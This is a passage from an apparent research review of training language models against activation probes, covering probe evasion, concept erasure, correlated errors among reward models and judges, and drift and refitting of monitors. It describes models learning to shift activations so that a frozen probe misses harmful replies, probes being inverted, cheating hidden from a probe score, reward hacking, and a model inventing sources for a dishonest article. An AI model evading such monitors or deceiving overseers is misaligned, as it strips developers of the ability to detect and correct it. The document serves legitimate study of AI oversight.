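If a concept keeps moving to new directions, developers could find and remove it again each time. Fel and colleagues tested this in another toy network, a small residual one with a nonlinear block on each side of the projection. They recomputed the projection every K steps during a 6,000-step run and measured how well probes could recover the unwanted feature, using R². This is the share of the feature's variation that a probe predicts, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one.

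They also tested whether the model still depended on a linear encoding by removing the feature's current linear direction and measuring task accuracy immediately afterwards. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it.

| | Refit every 20 steps or more | Refit every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, R² | 0.90 to 0.93 | at most 0.014 |
| Small neural network as probe, R² | not needed to find the feature | 0.99 |
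| Task accuracy just after a new removal | about 0.50 | 0.80 |

With slow refitting, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding before each removal. Removing it again cut accuracy below 0.652 because the new encoding shared directions with the core features, as in the worked example. With fast refitting, linear probes detected almost nothing, yet the network performed nearly as well as it would have without any intervention. It was still using the feature in a form that linear removal didn't affect.

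In that case, the information is in the second-order statistics. The average activation is the same for every value of the feature, so a linear probe can't detect it, but the way the numbers in the activation vary together still depends on the feature. At the Waterbirds layer where only a nonlinear probe could read the background, the two backgrounds also had matching average activations but different patterns of variation.

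A nonlinear encoding forms more slowly than a linear one, because later layers must learn to use it before it can improve task performance. Frequent refitting of the probe keeps removing the linear encoding, which gives the nonlinear one time to develop.

The boundary between 10 and 20 steps comes from one random seed, and it did not hold in a second version of the experiment, in which Fel and colleagues used five seeds and refitted every 20 steps. For the first 500 steps, the network rebuilt linear encodings, which a linear probe read with an average R² of 0.89 to 0.98 just before each refit. By step 600 to 800, every run kept nearly all its accuracy after a new removal. Late in training, the linear probe's R² was only 0.12 to 0.27, while a small neural network still reached about 0.95. A refitting schedule that seems safe in a short run may therefore produce a nonlinear encoding in a longer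 one.

A nonlinear probe's success doesn't by itself show that training has hidden anything. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed through its own computing power instead of revealing how the model represents a concept. In the toy network, a nonlinear probe could read the feature with an R² of about 0.94 even before training, once the linear encoding was removed. Training strengthened this nonlinear encoding and taught the later layers to use it. The accuracy test is better evidence that the network uses the feature, since a network that had stopped relying on it could not have scored 0.80.

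Larger models have not consistently developed the nonlinear encoding seen in the toy network. Refitting the removal at every training step produced no sign of one at DINOv2's final layer, where a nonlinear probe beat a linear probe by at most 0.004 AUROC. However, the readout there was linear, so it could not have used a nonlinear encoding. Language models trained against a constantly refitted harmfulness probe also showed little evidence of nonlinear encoding.

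The toy task strongly rewarded recovering the feature, which added about 15 percentage points of accuracy in the first version of the experiment and 18 in the second. A model that earns reward by cheating on its tasks may be under similar pressure. If the penalised concept contributes nothing to the reward, E[δx_u] is zero in the two-layer model, and the gradient does not push the model to rebuild the concept.

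## Why detectors of the same family can fail together

A held-out probe can stop working if it relies on some of the same evidence as the training probe and training removes that evidence. Linear probes for one concept at one layer usually share evidence because researchers fit them all to the same difference between activations with and without the concept. How much worse the held-out probe performs depends on how much evidence the probes share and how training changes the activations.

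### Probes that share a direction

Suppose lying moves a model's activations by an average of one unit along a direction e, which has length one. This shift is the average activation for lies minus the average for honest answers. A probe fitted to a limited set of examples finds e only roughly, because it also picks up accidental features of those examples:

w = 0.8e + 0.6n

Each probe has its own direction n, a unit vector perpendicular to e and to every other probe's n. Lying raises each probe's score by w·e = 0.8 on average, and this increase is the probe's signal.

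Now suppose training removes the signal of one probe, w₁, by making the smallest possible change to the shift. That change subtracts the part of the shift that lies along w₁:

new shift = e − 0.8w₁ = 0.36e − 0.48n₁

The training probe's signal is now 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.48 = 0. A held-out probe is unaffected by n₁, so its signal is 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288, or 36% of what it was.

With k training probes, the smallest change subtracts the same multiple c of each. A training probe then loses c through its own term and 0.64c through each of the other k − 1, because any two probes have w₁·w₂ = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. These losses must add up to 0.8, so c = 0.8/(0.36 + 0.64k). A held-out probe loses 0.64c for each training probe, and the share of its signal that remains is

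0.36/(0.36 + 0.64k)

| Training probes | Signal left in a held-out probe | Its AUROC | AUROC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The AUROCs assume normally distributed noise of equal size in every direction, and a signal that starts at three times the standard deviation of the noise in a probe's score. The refitted probe does better because, with enough labelled examples, it can point along whatever shift remains. After ten training probes, the shift still has 23% of its original length.

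This edit is idealised, and real training might not make it. Training could instead leave e unchanged and add −1.33n₁ to the shift, which would also bring the training probe's signal to zero but leave every held-out probe with its full signal. Or it could delete e, and every probe would fail. The training probe's score is the same in all three cases, so we can't infer from it how much signal the held-out probes retain.

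The number of training probes affects how these changes compare in size. Against one probe, the smallest edit has length 0.8, deleting the concept has length 1, and cancelling the probe through its own n has length 1.33. Against ten, the smallest edit has length 0.97 and is almost the same as deleting the concept, while cancelling each probe separately has length 4.2. Gradient descent would find the smallest edit if it could adjust the shift directly, because the gradient of each probe's score points along that probe. In practice it adjusts parameters that affect every text the model processes, and the rest of the loss may be lower if the model keeps the concept or rebuilds it elsewhere.

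Real probes can overlap much less than these. Wehner and Fritz compared ten toxicity probes fitted to different subsets of their data and found an average cosine similarity (1 for probes that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.25, against 0.64 in the example. They expect such probes to be less likely to share failures. If all the overlap came from one shared direction, lower similarity would slow the loss of signal but not prevent it. By the same calculation, a held-out probe would keep 75% of its signal after training against one probe and 23% after ten.

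### When no linear probe can work

In the example, some signal remains however many training probes are used. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that the whole family fails if and only if the shift itself disappears, so that activations with and without the concept have the same average.

Their theorem is about what they call linear guardedness. A layer linearly guards a concept if no linear probe can predict the concept with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which gives every example the same score. This must hold for every convex loss, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The usual losses for fitting probes are convex.

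The proof relies on Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Let a share p of the examples be lies, let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations for lies and honest answers, and take any linear probe with weights w and constant b. Applying the inequality to each class separately gives

average loss ≥ p·L(w·m₁ + b, lie) + (1 − p)·L(w·m₀ + b, honest)

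If m₁ and m₀ are equal, both terms on the right contain the same score, so the right-hand side is the loss from giving every example that score. This loss can't be lower than that of the best constant guess, so the probe can't beat the best constant guess.

The argument holds for any w, so it covers training probes, held-out probes and linear probes that nobody has fitted yet. This is a rare case where the failure of an entire family can be established. The converse also holds. If the averages differ, the gradient of the standard classification loss at the best constant guess points along the difference, and a small step in that direction produces a probe that beats guessing.

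The failure of a probe used in training is weak evidence that the rest of its family has failed. Bringing one probe's signal to zero puts only one condition on the difference between the two classes' average activations, while making the averages equal requires all of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in that difference to be zero. A developer with labelled examples can compare the two averages directly.

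The theorem is about average loss, and AUROC can behave differently. Suppose honest answers always score 0, while two thirds of lies score −1 and the remaining third score 2. Both groups average 0, but a probe with its sign reversed would rank a lie above an honest answer two thirds of the time. Because of sampling, averages that match exactly on the examples used to remove a concept also may not match on new ones (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

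Belrose and colleagues also derived LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the smallest edit, measured by average squared change, that makes the averages equal. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes a single direction after rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced an older method that is closer to the worked example. That method fits a linear classifier, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what is left. A single deletion isn't enough because several directions can each carry part of the concept.

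### Equal averages at DINOv2's ninth layer

The theorem does not cover nonlinear probes. In the Waterbirds experiment, Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2, and only nonlinear probes could still detect the background there. Equal averages explain why the original and refitted linear probes both performed close to chance at that layer. Even a nonlinear probe fitted before training and never updated kept an AUROC above 0.98.

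Even when two kinds of scene have the same average activation, the way the activation's numbers vary together can fully distinguish them. For example, suppose land scenes produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and water scenes produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so no linear probe beats a constant guess. But the absolute value of the sum of the two numbers is 2 for every land scene and 0 for every water scene.

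A network can compute the absolute value of a + b in one step with rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. The absolute value is ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b). A linear probe placed after these units would separate the scenes perfectly. Fel and colleagues say that linear probes soon worked again in DINOv2's later layers because of this kind of computation.

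Nonlinear probes can fail too. When Fel and colleagues applied the same method at DINOv2's final layer, the refitted nonlinear probe failed along with the original linear one. At layer 9, however, the original linear probe still worked after interventions that penalized the model's reliance on the background. Its AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 1.0, and the penalties improved worst-group accuracy more than LEACE did.

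### Earlier attempts to remove a concept

Fairness researchers ran into this problem years before anyone proposed training language models against lie detectors. They wanted classifiers that could not use a person's race or gender, and one approach was to train them against a detector for that attribute.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. A small network encoded each tweet as a list of numbers. One classifier used these numbers to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, used them to predict the author's race, gender or age. Gradients from the adversary changed the encoder to make the adversary fail, while the adversary kept learning. The adversary was therefore a training detector with an attached score and constant refitting.

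The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance in these balanced datasets. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets.

| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
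| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The fresh classifier kept between 41% and 84% of its above-chance accuracy. Adversarial training therefore also weakened a detector that had taken no part in it, but it removed much less of the information than the adversary's own score suggested. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap between the two classifiers. If the encoder had learned to hide the attributes only in its own training tweets, a fresh classifier would have scored about 50% on those tweets, but it scored between 58% and 64%.

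Using several adversaries at once had mixed effects. In the same experiment, two adversaries left the fresh classifier at 57.4%, slightly worse than with one, while five reduced it to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Training against more detectors can remove more of what a family shares, as in the worked example, but here it disrupted the main task before the removal was complete.

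In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to protect against nonlinear classifiers too, using kernels, which are formulas for the similarity of two activations. Using a kernel amounts to computing extra features from each activation, such as products of its numbers, and fitting a linear probe to those features. The theorem on equal averages then applies to the features, so all probes that are linear in a given set of features fail together if each feature has the same average with and without the concept.

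Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. Before removal, classifiers using any of the kernels could label words as male- or female-biased with over 99% accuracy. The researchers removed gender from the features of one kernel, trained a network to make the corresponding change to the original vectors, and tested classifiers on the result. After removal with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel and settings was right 59% of the time, on average, but one using a polynomial kernel with different settings was right 98% of the time. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97%, whichever kernel they had used for the removal, and combining all the kernels gave no better protection. Linear classifiers reached only 54% to 65% throughout.

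Failure spread from the targeted kernel to linear classifiers, but hardly at all to more flexible ones. Even changing the kernel's settings was enough to avoid the failure, so a "detector family" can be much narrower than its name suggests. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that removing a concept within one kernel's features protects only against detectors that are linear in those features. Full protection requires the concept and the activations to be statistically independent, which is harder to optimize for. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described the general problem as largely open.

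In these experiments, researchers tried to remove a concept completely, but a newly trained classifier could usually still detect it. This weakens the argument that training must defeat every detector. However, those classifiers were trained on labelled examples from after the removal. A held-out probe fitted earlier has not been trained on such examples, so the results are less reassuring about monitoring.

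### Reward models with a common origin

The detectors discussed so far shared evidence because they read the same activations. Separate models can also share errors if they learned from similar data. Reward models, which score responses by how likely people are to prefer them, are a good test because developers routinely train language models to produce responses that score higher.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

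The reward models began to disagree once one of them influenced the responses. When one reward model picked the best of several candidates, the others rated its choices lower than it did, though those from the same pretraining run gave much higher ratings than those from other runs. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, and it grew most between reward models with different pretraining. Held-out reward models could therefore catch some of the errors that training exploited, and they caught more when they had less in common with the reward model used in training.

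Combining reward models helped for the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues scored several summaries of each Reddit post with five reward models and chose the summary with the highest average score. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with ones from the unaligned model.

| Reward used to choose summaries | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
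| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

Some flaws remained because all five reward models in the ensemble rewarded them. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed their numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves responses far from the examples the reward models learned from, where they all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

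The larger reward model in these comparisons was a kind of held-out detector, since its score was never used in training. But it had learned from the same preference data as the other reward models, so keeping its score out of training was not enough to make its evaluations independent of theirs. Ratings from PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data, revealed more reward hacking. They fell as reinforcement learning moved the model being trained further from its starting point.

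Preference data may be one source of shared errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlate with how predictable a response is to particular language models. It suggests that reward models may have learned to favour the style of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose responses are common in widely used preference datasets.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

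Developers can go further and use judges from different companies, but these judges may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although no public source connects the two models. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

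Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also tested nine models as judges of free-text answers. After controlling for the judged models' accuracy, they found that each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. A judge is therefore likely to miss errors it would have made itself.

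The effect on a panel of judges is easy to calculate. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and stronger dependence among the most accurate models. However many judges developers add, the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 in the first study and 4.8 in the second.

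Nobody had trained a model against any of these judges, so the correlations describe blind spots the judges already had. They show where training could find responses that mislead many judges at once, though not how much training against one judge would weaken the others. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, a model that learned to satisfy one judge would have satisfied the whole panel.

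Detectors with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models and specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria, and found that the two tended to make the same errors. Similar training could explain this, but so could an overly literal reading of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct grades. The study could not separate these causes.

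## What held-out probes still read after training on a probe

Several research groups have trained language models with a probe's score in the loss or the preference labels, then tested other probes on the trained models. New linear probes, fitted after training, could usually detect the concept about as well as before. Of the probes fitted before training, some kept almost all their accuracy, but one ended up ranking harmful answers below safe ones.

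### Toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz asked Gemma-3-1B to respond to toxic comments from a public dataset. They used a version without alignment training because the chat version rarely gave toxic replies. A text classifier, which had also supplied the labels for fitting the probes, classified 23% of the original model's replies as toxic.

Their first method was direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

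loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x))])

p is the probability the model in training assigns to a response, p₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the original. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz chose one set of response pairs using the text classifier, another using a single probe, and a third using the average of ten probes. They then tested two held-out probes and two refitted ones. The last three columns give AUROCs.

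| Judge of the pairs | Toxic replies after training | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-out probes did worst after the training that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences based on a probe's scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects, because it has to tell high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. Preferences from a text classifier would not have this effect.

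This explanation is incomplete, because the probe doesn't appear in the DPO loss. The probe scored the original model's responses once, before training, and the model then trained only on pairs of texts, as it did with the classifier. Learning the classifier's preferences also requires telling toxic text from harmless text. The probe may have chosen pairs that differ more clearly in the features at its layer, but Wehner and Fritz leave the cause to future work.

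The differences may also be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and warn that the results are noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 replies. If the AUROCs come from replies like these, the first row is based on about 11 toxic ones, and the figure of 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as its distance from 0.938. The refitted probes in that row also did worse than the held-out ones, even though they were fitted to the trained model's own activations. They may have had too few toxic examples to learn from. Wehner and Fritz fitted each original probe on 500 replies. In that many replies, the original model would produce about 115 toxic ones and the trained model about 55.

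The second method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a set of texts. Wehner and Fritz trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss. They intended this for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

| Penalty | Toxic replies after training | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
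|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes, used in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

With one probe in the loss, that probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower than without a penalty, while the held-out probes' AUROC was only 0.010 lower. We would expect this if the model had learned to evade that particular probe slightly. But the penalty prevented only three toxic replies in a hundred, so it put little effective pressure on the model. By the earlier calculation for probes that overlap as little as these, a held-out probe would keep 23% of its signal once ten training probes had lost all of theirs. Here the training probes lost almost none, so the experiment can't show what would have happened to the held-out probes if the training probes had failed.

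### Drift without pressure on the probe

Ordinary training can also make a probe obsolete. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, drift left probes near chance even though nothing in the loss opposed them. Another kind of training in the same paper pushed activations towards a reconstruction made from a text description of them. Newly fitted probes then failed too, because the training had removed the content. These experiments used small models, mostly with one random seed each.

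Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured drift in larger models. Duan fitted probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four properties: harmfulness, private information, high-stakes situations, and whether a request that looks unsafe really is. Duan then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, behave safely or remove private information, without using any probe in training. The usual form of fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUROC by a median of 0.037. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable, in about 14%. Refitting the probe in 42 cases recovered a median of 98% of the loss.

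A probe's detection rate can also fall much more than its AUROC. Across all the updates Duan tested, including forms of compression that did little damage, the AUROC of harmfulness probes fell by a median of 0.024. But the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

A fall of 0.05 after training against a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to evade it. Larger falls are less common without such training, but they still occur.

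### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a much stronger intervention, in which only the probe trained the model to behave better. Libon and colleagues began with two models that complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which had never been trained to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The max(0, 1 + score) loss applied to each token of a reply, and the KL penalty applied to unrelated, harmless conversations. The model never saw an example of a good reply to a harmful request.

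When the probe stayed frozen, its loss went to zero while the models kept giving harmful help. Their average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how useful replies are to someone with a harmful aim, stayed above 0.40. Stopping the harmful replies would also have lowered the probe's score, but it was apparently easier to learn to move the activations of harmful and harmless replies together across the probe's boundary. Premise 2 held here even though nothing in the loss rewarded harmful replies.

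Libon and colleagues then refitted the probe after every model update, using labelled texts and the model's current activations. Shifting all the activations no longer helped the model evade the probe, since the boundary moved with them, and harmful compliance fell. They tried single probes and sets of up to 64, which flagged a token if any probe in the set did. Some probes had nonlinear features as inputs.

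The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.70 with sixteen nonlinear probes and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. When asked for an article arguing that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and supposedly suppressed documents, while the trained model replied that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

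The changes in harmfulness were less clear-cut. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies from the selected models. Asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other replies only appeared to comply, or broke down into repeated or meaningless text, especially from Mistral. The probe's penalty applied to harmful content but didn't determine what should replace it, so a low harmfulness score sometimes reflected a damaged answer instead of a better one.

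After training with continuously updated probes, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes from scratch and tested them on 250 unused examples of each class.

| Model tested | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training on one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training on sixteen nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

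A linear probe could still read the concepts even after the model was trained against nonlinear probes. These results are strong evidence against the prediction that every linear probe must fail. Each new probe used the same labelled data as the probes in the loss, so it was close to the classifier that the next training step would have used. But because of that shared data, it could also miss what those probes missed. The figures also come from the best layer in each model, so they wouldn't show whether a concept had become unreadable at another layer.

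A new probe can detect a concept even when the behaviour has improved. In another of the trained model's harmless "bomb" recipes, the new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A monitor that flags individual tokens might raise a false alarm there.

### Does refitting destroy readability?

Seven months before these results, Neel Nanda made a different prediction about refitting in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He thought developers could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, but he worried that retraining the probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, would produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all. He also expected refitting to make the training more effective. He presented all of this as intuition that needed testing.

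Two of Nanda's expectations held up. Refitting improved behaviour more, and new linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on models trained against frozen ones. His main worry received much less support. In the most thorough version of refitting, Libon and colleagues discarded the probe after every update and fitted a new one from scratch. Linear probes fitted after this training still had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.90 at the best layer. However, some later layers became harder to read, which didn't happen with frozen or continuously updated probes. A developer could still monitor the concept at a different layer, but this is the kind of damage Nanda described.

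Fifty steps may be too few to answer the question. In the toy network that developed a nonlinear encoding, linear probes worked well for the first 500 steps. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that a model that has only moved its representations linearly will probably keep doing so. The reply was that continued refitting will eventually make probing impossible, because it puts direct pressure on "the property of being probeable".

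The longest relevant run supports the commenter. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness training on Mistral and extended it to 400 updates. Refitted linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, and their advantage was similar in a comparison model trained without the harmfulness penalty. These results don't rule out a slower change. The run used a single seed, and the pressure may have weakened during the run because the activations grew and the training procedure excluded tokens whose activations exceeded twice their normal size. The model also had no task reward that depended on using the harmfulness concept, whereas the toy network lost accuracy whenever it couldn't use the unwanted feature.

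### When older probes stop working

Developers who have held back a probe fitted before training also want to know whether they can still trust that one.

Fel and colleagues got discouraging results when training sent gradients through the probe, although the result differs when the score serves only as a reward. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe in the loss was fixed or refitted. New linear probes reached 0.84 to 0.86 on the same models. In comparison runs without the harmfulness penalty, the original probe stayed at 0.87, so ordinary drift can't explain the fall.

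The frozen probe's failure also looks more serious because the order of its scores had changed too, so a lower threshold could not have repaired the monitor in these runs. After 400 updates on Mistral, the probe's AUROC was 0.30, which means it usually rated a harmful answer as safer than a safe one.

The penalty acted at layer 19, but it also damaged probes that had no part in training. Probes fitted before the training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. This is the clearest support in these experiments for premise 3, that a change which defeats the training detector carries over to others. The probe's gradient reaches every earlier block, and later layers build on the result. A developer with only the old probes therefore could not fix the problem by switching to another layer, but could by refitting a probe at the same layer.

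Fel and colleagues found much less damage to probes when they tried to prevent sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open language model. Ordinary preference training made it much more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected, although a language model judged less than 1% of the training data to be sycophantic. The researchers penalised OLMo 3 when its preference between two responses depended on a sycophancy direction in its activations. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, and the model kept the other benefits of the training. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe had a perfect AUROC throughout.

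That fall is no larger than ordinary fine-tuning often causes. The penalty was also milder in one respect than the harmfulness loss, because it discouraged the model from using the direction but did not directly train it to lower the score. The refitted probe's perfect score is good evidence that the concept was still readable, but poor evidence of how much of it remained, because two groups of activations that start very far apart can move much closer together before any of their scores overlap.

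### Training to evade and training to behave

Models that researchers trained to evade probes have also evaded some probes that were not used in training. This result has limited bearing on alignment training, where a model can usually do well by giving up the unwanted behaviour. Evasion training rewards the model only if it keeps that behaviour while lowering the detector's score.

The experiments differ widely in how strongly the rest of the loss favours the behaviour. In the harmfulness experiments, nothing rewarded harmful answers. In the sycophancy experiment, the preference data made the model more sycophantic as a side effect of teaching it other things. Supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments came closest to a direct conflict, because one part of the loss rewarded predicting toxic text while the probe penalised toxicity. Held-out probes still worked after this training, but the penalty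 was too weak to change the model's behaviour much.

None of these experiments reproduced the case that worries critics most, in which cheating earns a high reward and training puts strong pressure on the probe's score over a long period.

### The limits of refitting

Refitting probes restored monitoring in nearly every experiment here, but it requires labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour. For harmfulness, Libon and colleagues could take 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. Developers have no comparable collection of a model's real attempts to deceive them. Successful training also makes new examples rarer, as happened with Gemma's toxic replies.

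Mapping the new activations back to the old ones would avoid this difficulty. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Duan fitted such maps on unlabelled texts, and the original probe recovered in all 111 cases that needed repair. But the fine-tuning in that paper did not target a probe. If training against a probe mainly changes the activations on examples of misbehaviour, and the unlabelled texts contain hardly any, the map might not learn to reverse that change.

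It also matters who wrote the test text. Wehner and Fritz tested probes on their model's own replies, but toxicity is easy to see in the text itself. The AUROCs for refitted harmfulness probes come mainly from running the trained model on answers it didn't write. These tests measure whether the model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless text in its input. They don't show that the same probe would respond if the model were planning something harmful and concealing it.

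Libon and colleagues fitted their dishonesty probes on cases where the model was instructed to deceive. New probes fitted this way separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but they did far worse on lies told under pressure in MASK. Their AUROC on MASK was 0.73 before the model was trained on a probe, 0.72 after training on a linear probe and 0.69 after training on nonlinear ones.

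The gap is larger than it may appear. Suppose a probe's scores for lies and for honest answers are normally distributed with the same spread, and a developer accepts false alarms on 5% of honest answers.

| AUROC | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.73 | 22% |
| 0.69 | 17% |

Training against the probes caused little of this weakness, since the original model was already hard to monitor on MASK. New probes reached AUROCs from 0.93 to 1.00 on other data that was not used to train or select the models. A refitted probe can therefore transfer to new texts, but its score on the data used to fit it is weak evidence of how well it detects other kinds of lies.

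Nearly all the probes tested here are also linear classifiers for the same concept, fitted to similar labelled text. The successful refits show that training against one linear probe need not make all others fail. They don't show whether a nonlinear probe fitted before training, an activation oracle or a text monitor would still work when an old linear probe fails.

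## What changes when the probe score is only a reward

The clearest damage to an original probe came from training that sent gradients through it. Using the probe's score only as a reward avoids this, because training treats the score as a plain number and sends no gradient through the probe. Fel and colleagues compared the two designs and found that the original probe stayed far more accurate when its score was only a reward. But a model can still learn to write text that scores well without behaving as developers intended, especially if hidden misbehaviour earns more reward than good behaviour.

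### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a model cheats on 40% of its attempts at a task, and a probe gives cheating attempts a score of 2 and honest ones a score of 0. The average score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Training could halve this average by making the model cheat half as often, or by changing the activations so that cheating scores 1 instead of 2 while the model cheats as often as before.

Fel and colleagues separate these two effects in an equation. For a prompt x, the model writes a text τ, and the probe gives the token at position t a score sₜ. The cost of the text is

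C(τ) = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(sₜ)

where the sum runs over the tokens. The function ρ turns a score into a cost that is never negative, such as max(0, 1 + sₜ), and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later tokens less weight. Let π(τ|x) be the probability that the model writes τ in response to x, and let ∇ denote the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient of the average cost is then

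E[C(τ) ∇log π(τ|x)] + E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ′(sₜ) ∇sₜ]

where E averages over prompts and the texts the model writes, and ρ′ is the slope of ρ.

The two terms come from the product rule. For one prompt, the average cost is the sum over all possible texts of π(τ|x) × C(τ), and both factors depend on the parameters. Differentiating the probability gives the term on the left, which makes texts with a high cost less likely. Differentiating the cost gives the term on the right, which changes the model's activations on a text it has already written. An attached score includes both terms, and detaching it removes the one on the right.

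Training can still change the activations when the score is detached, because the same parameters determine both the text and the activations. The same text may therefore score differently after an update. Developers can prevent this by computing the score with a frozen copy of the original model.

| Design | What training can change to lower the cost |
|---|---|
| Attached score, current model | The text and the activations behind it |
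| Detached score, current model | The text; the activations change only as a side effect |
| Detached score, frozen model | Only the text |

### A forbidden file

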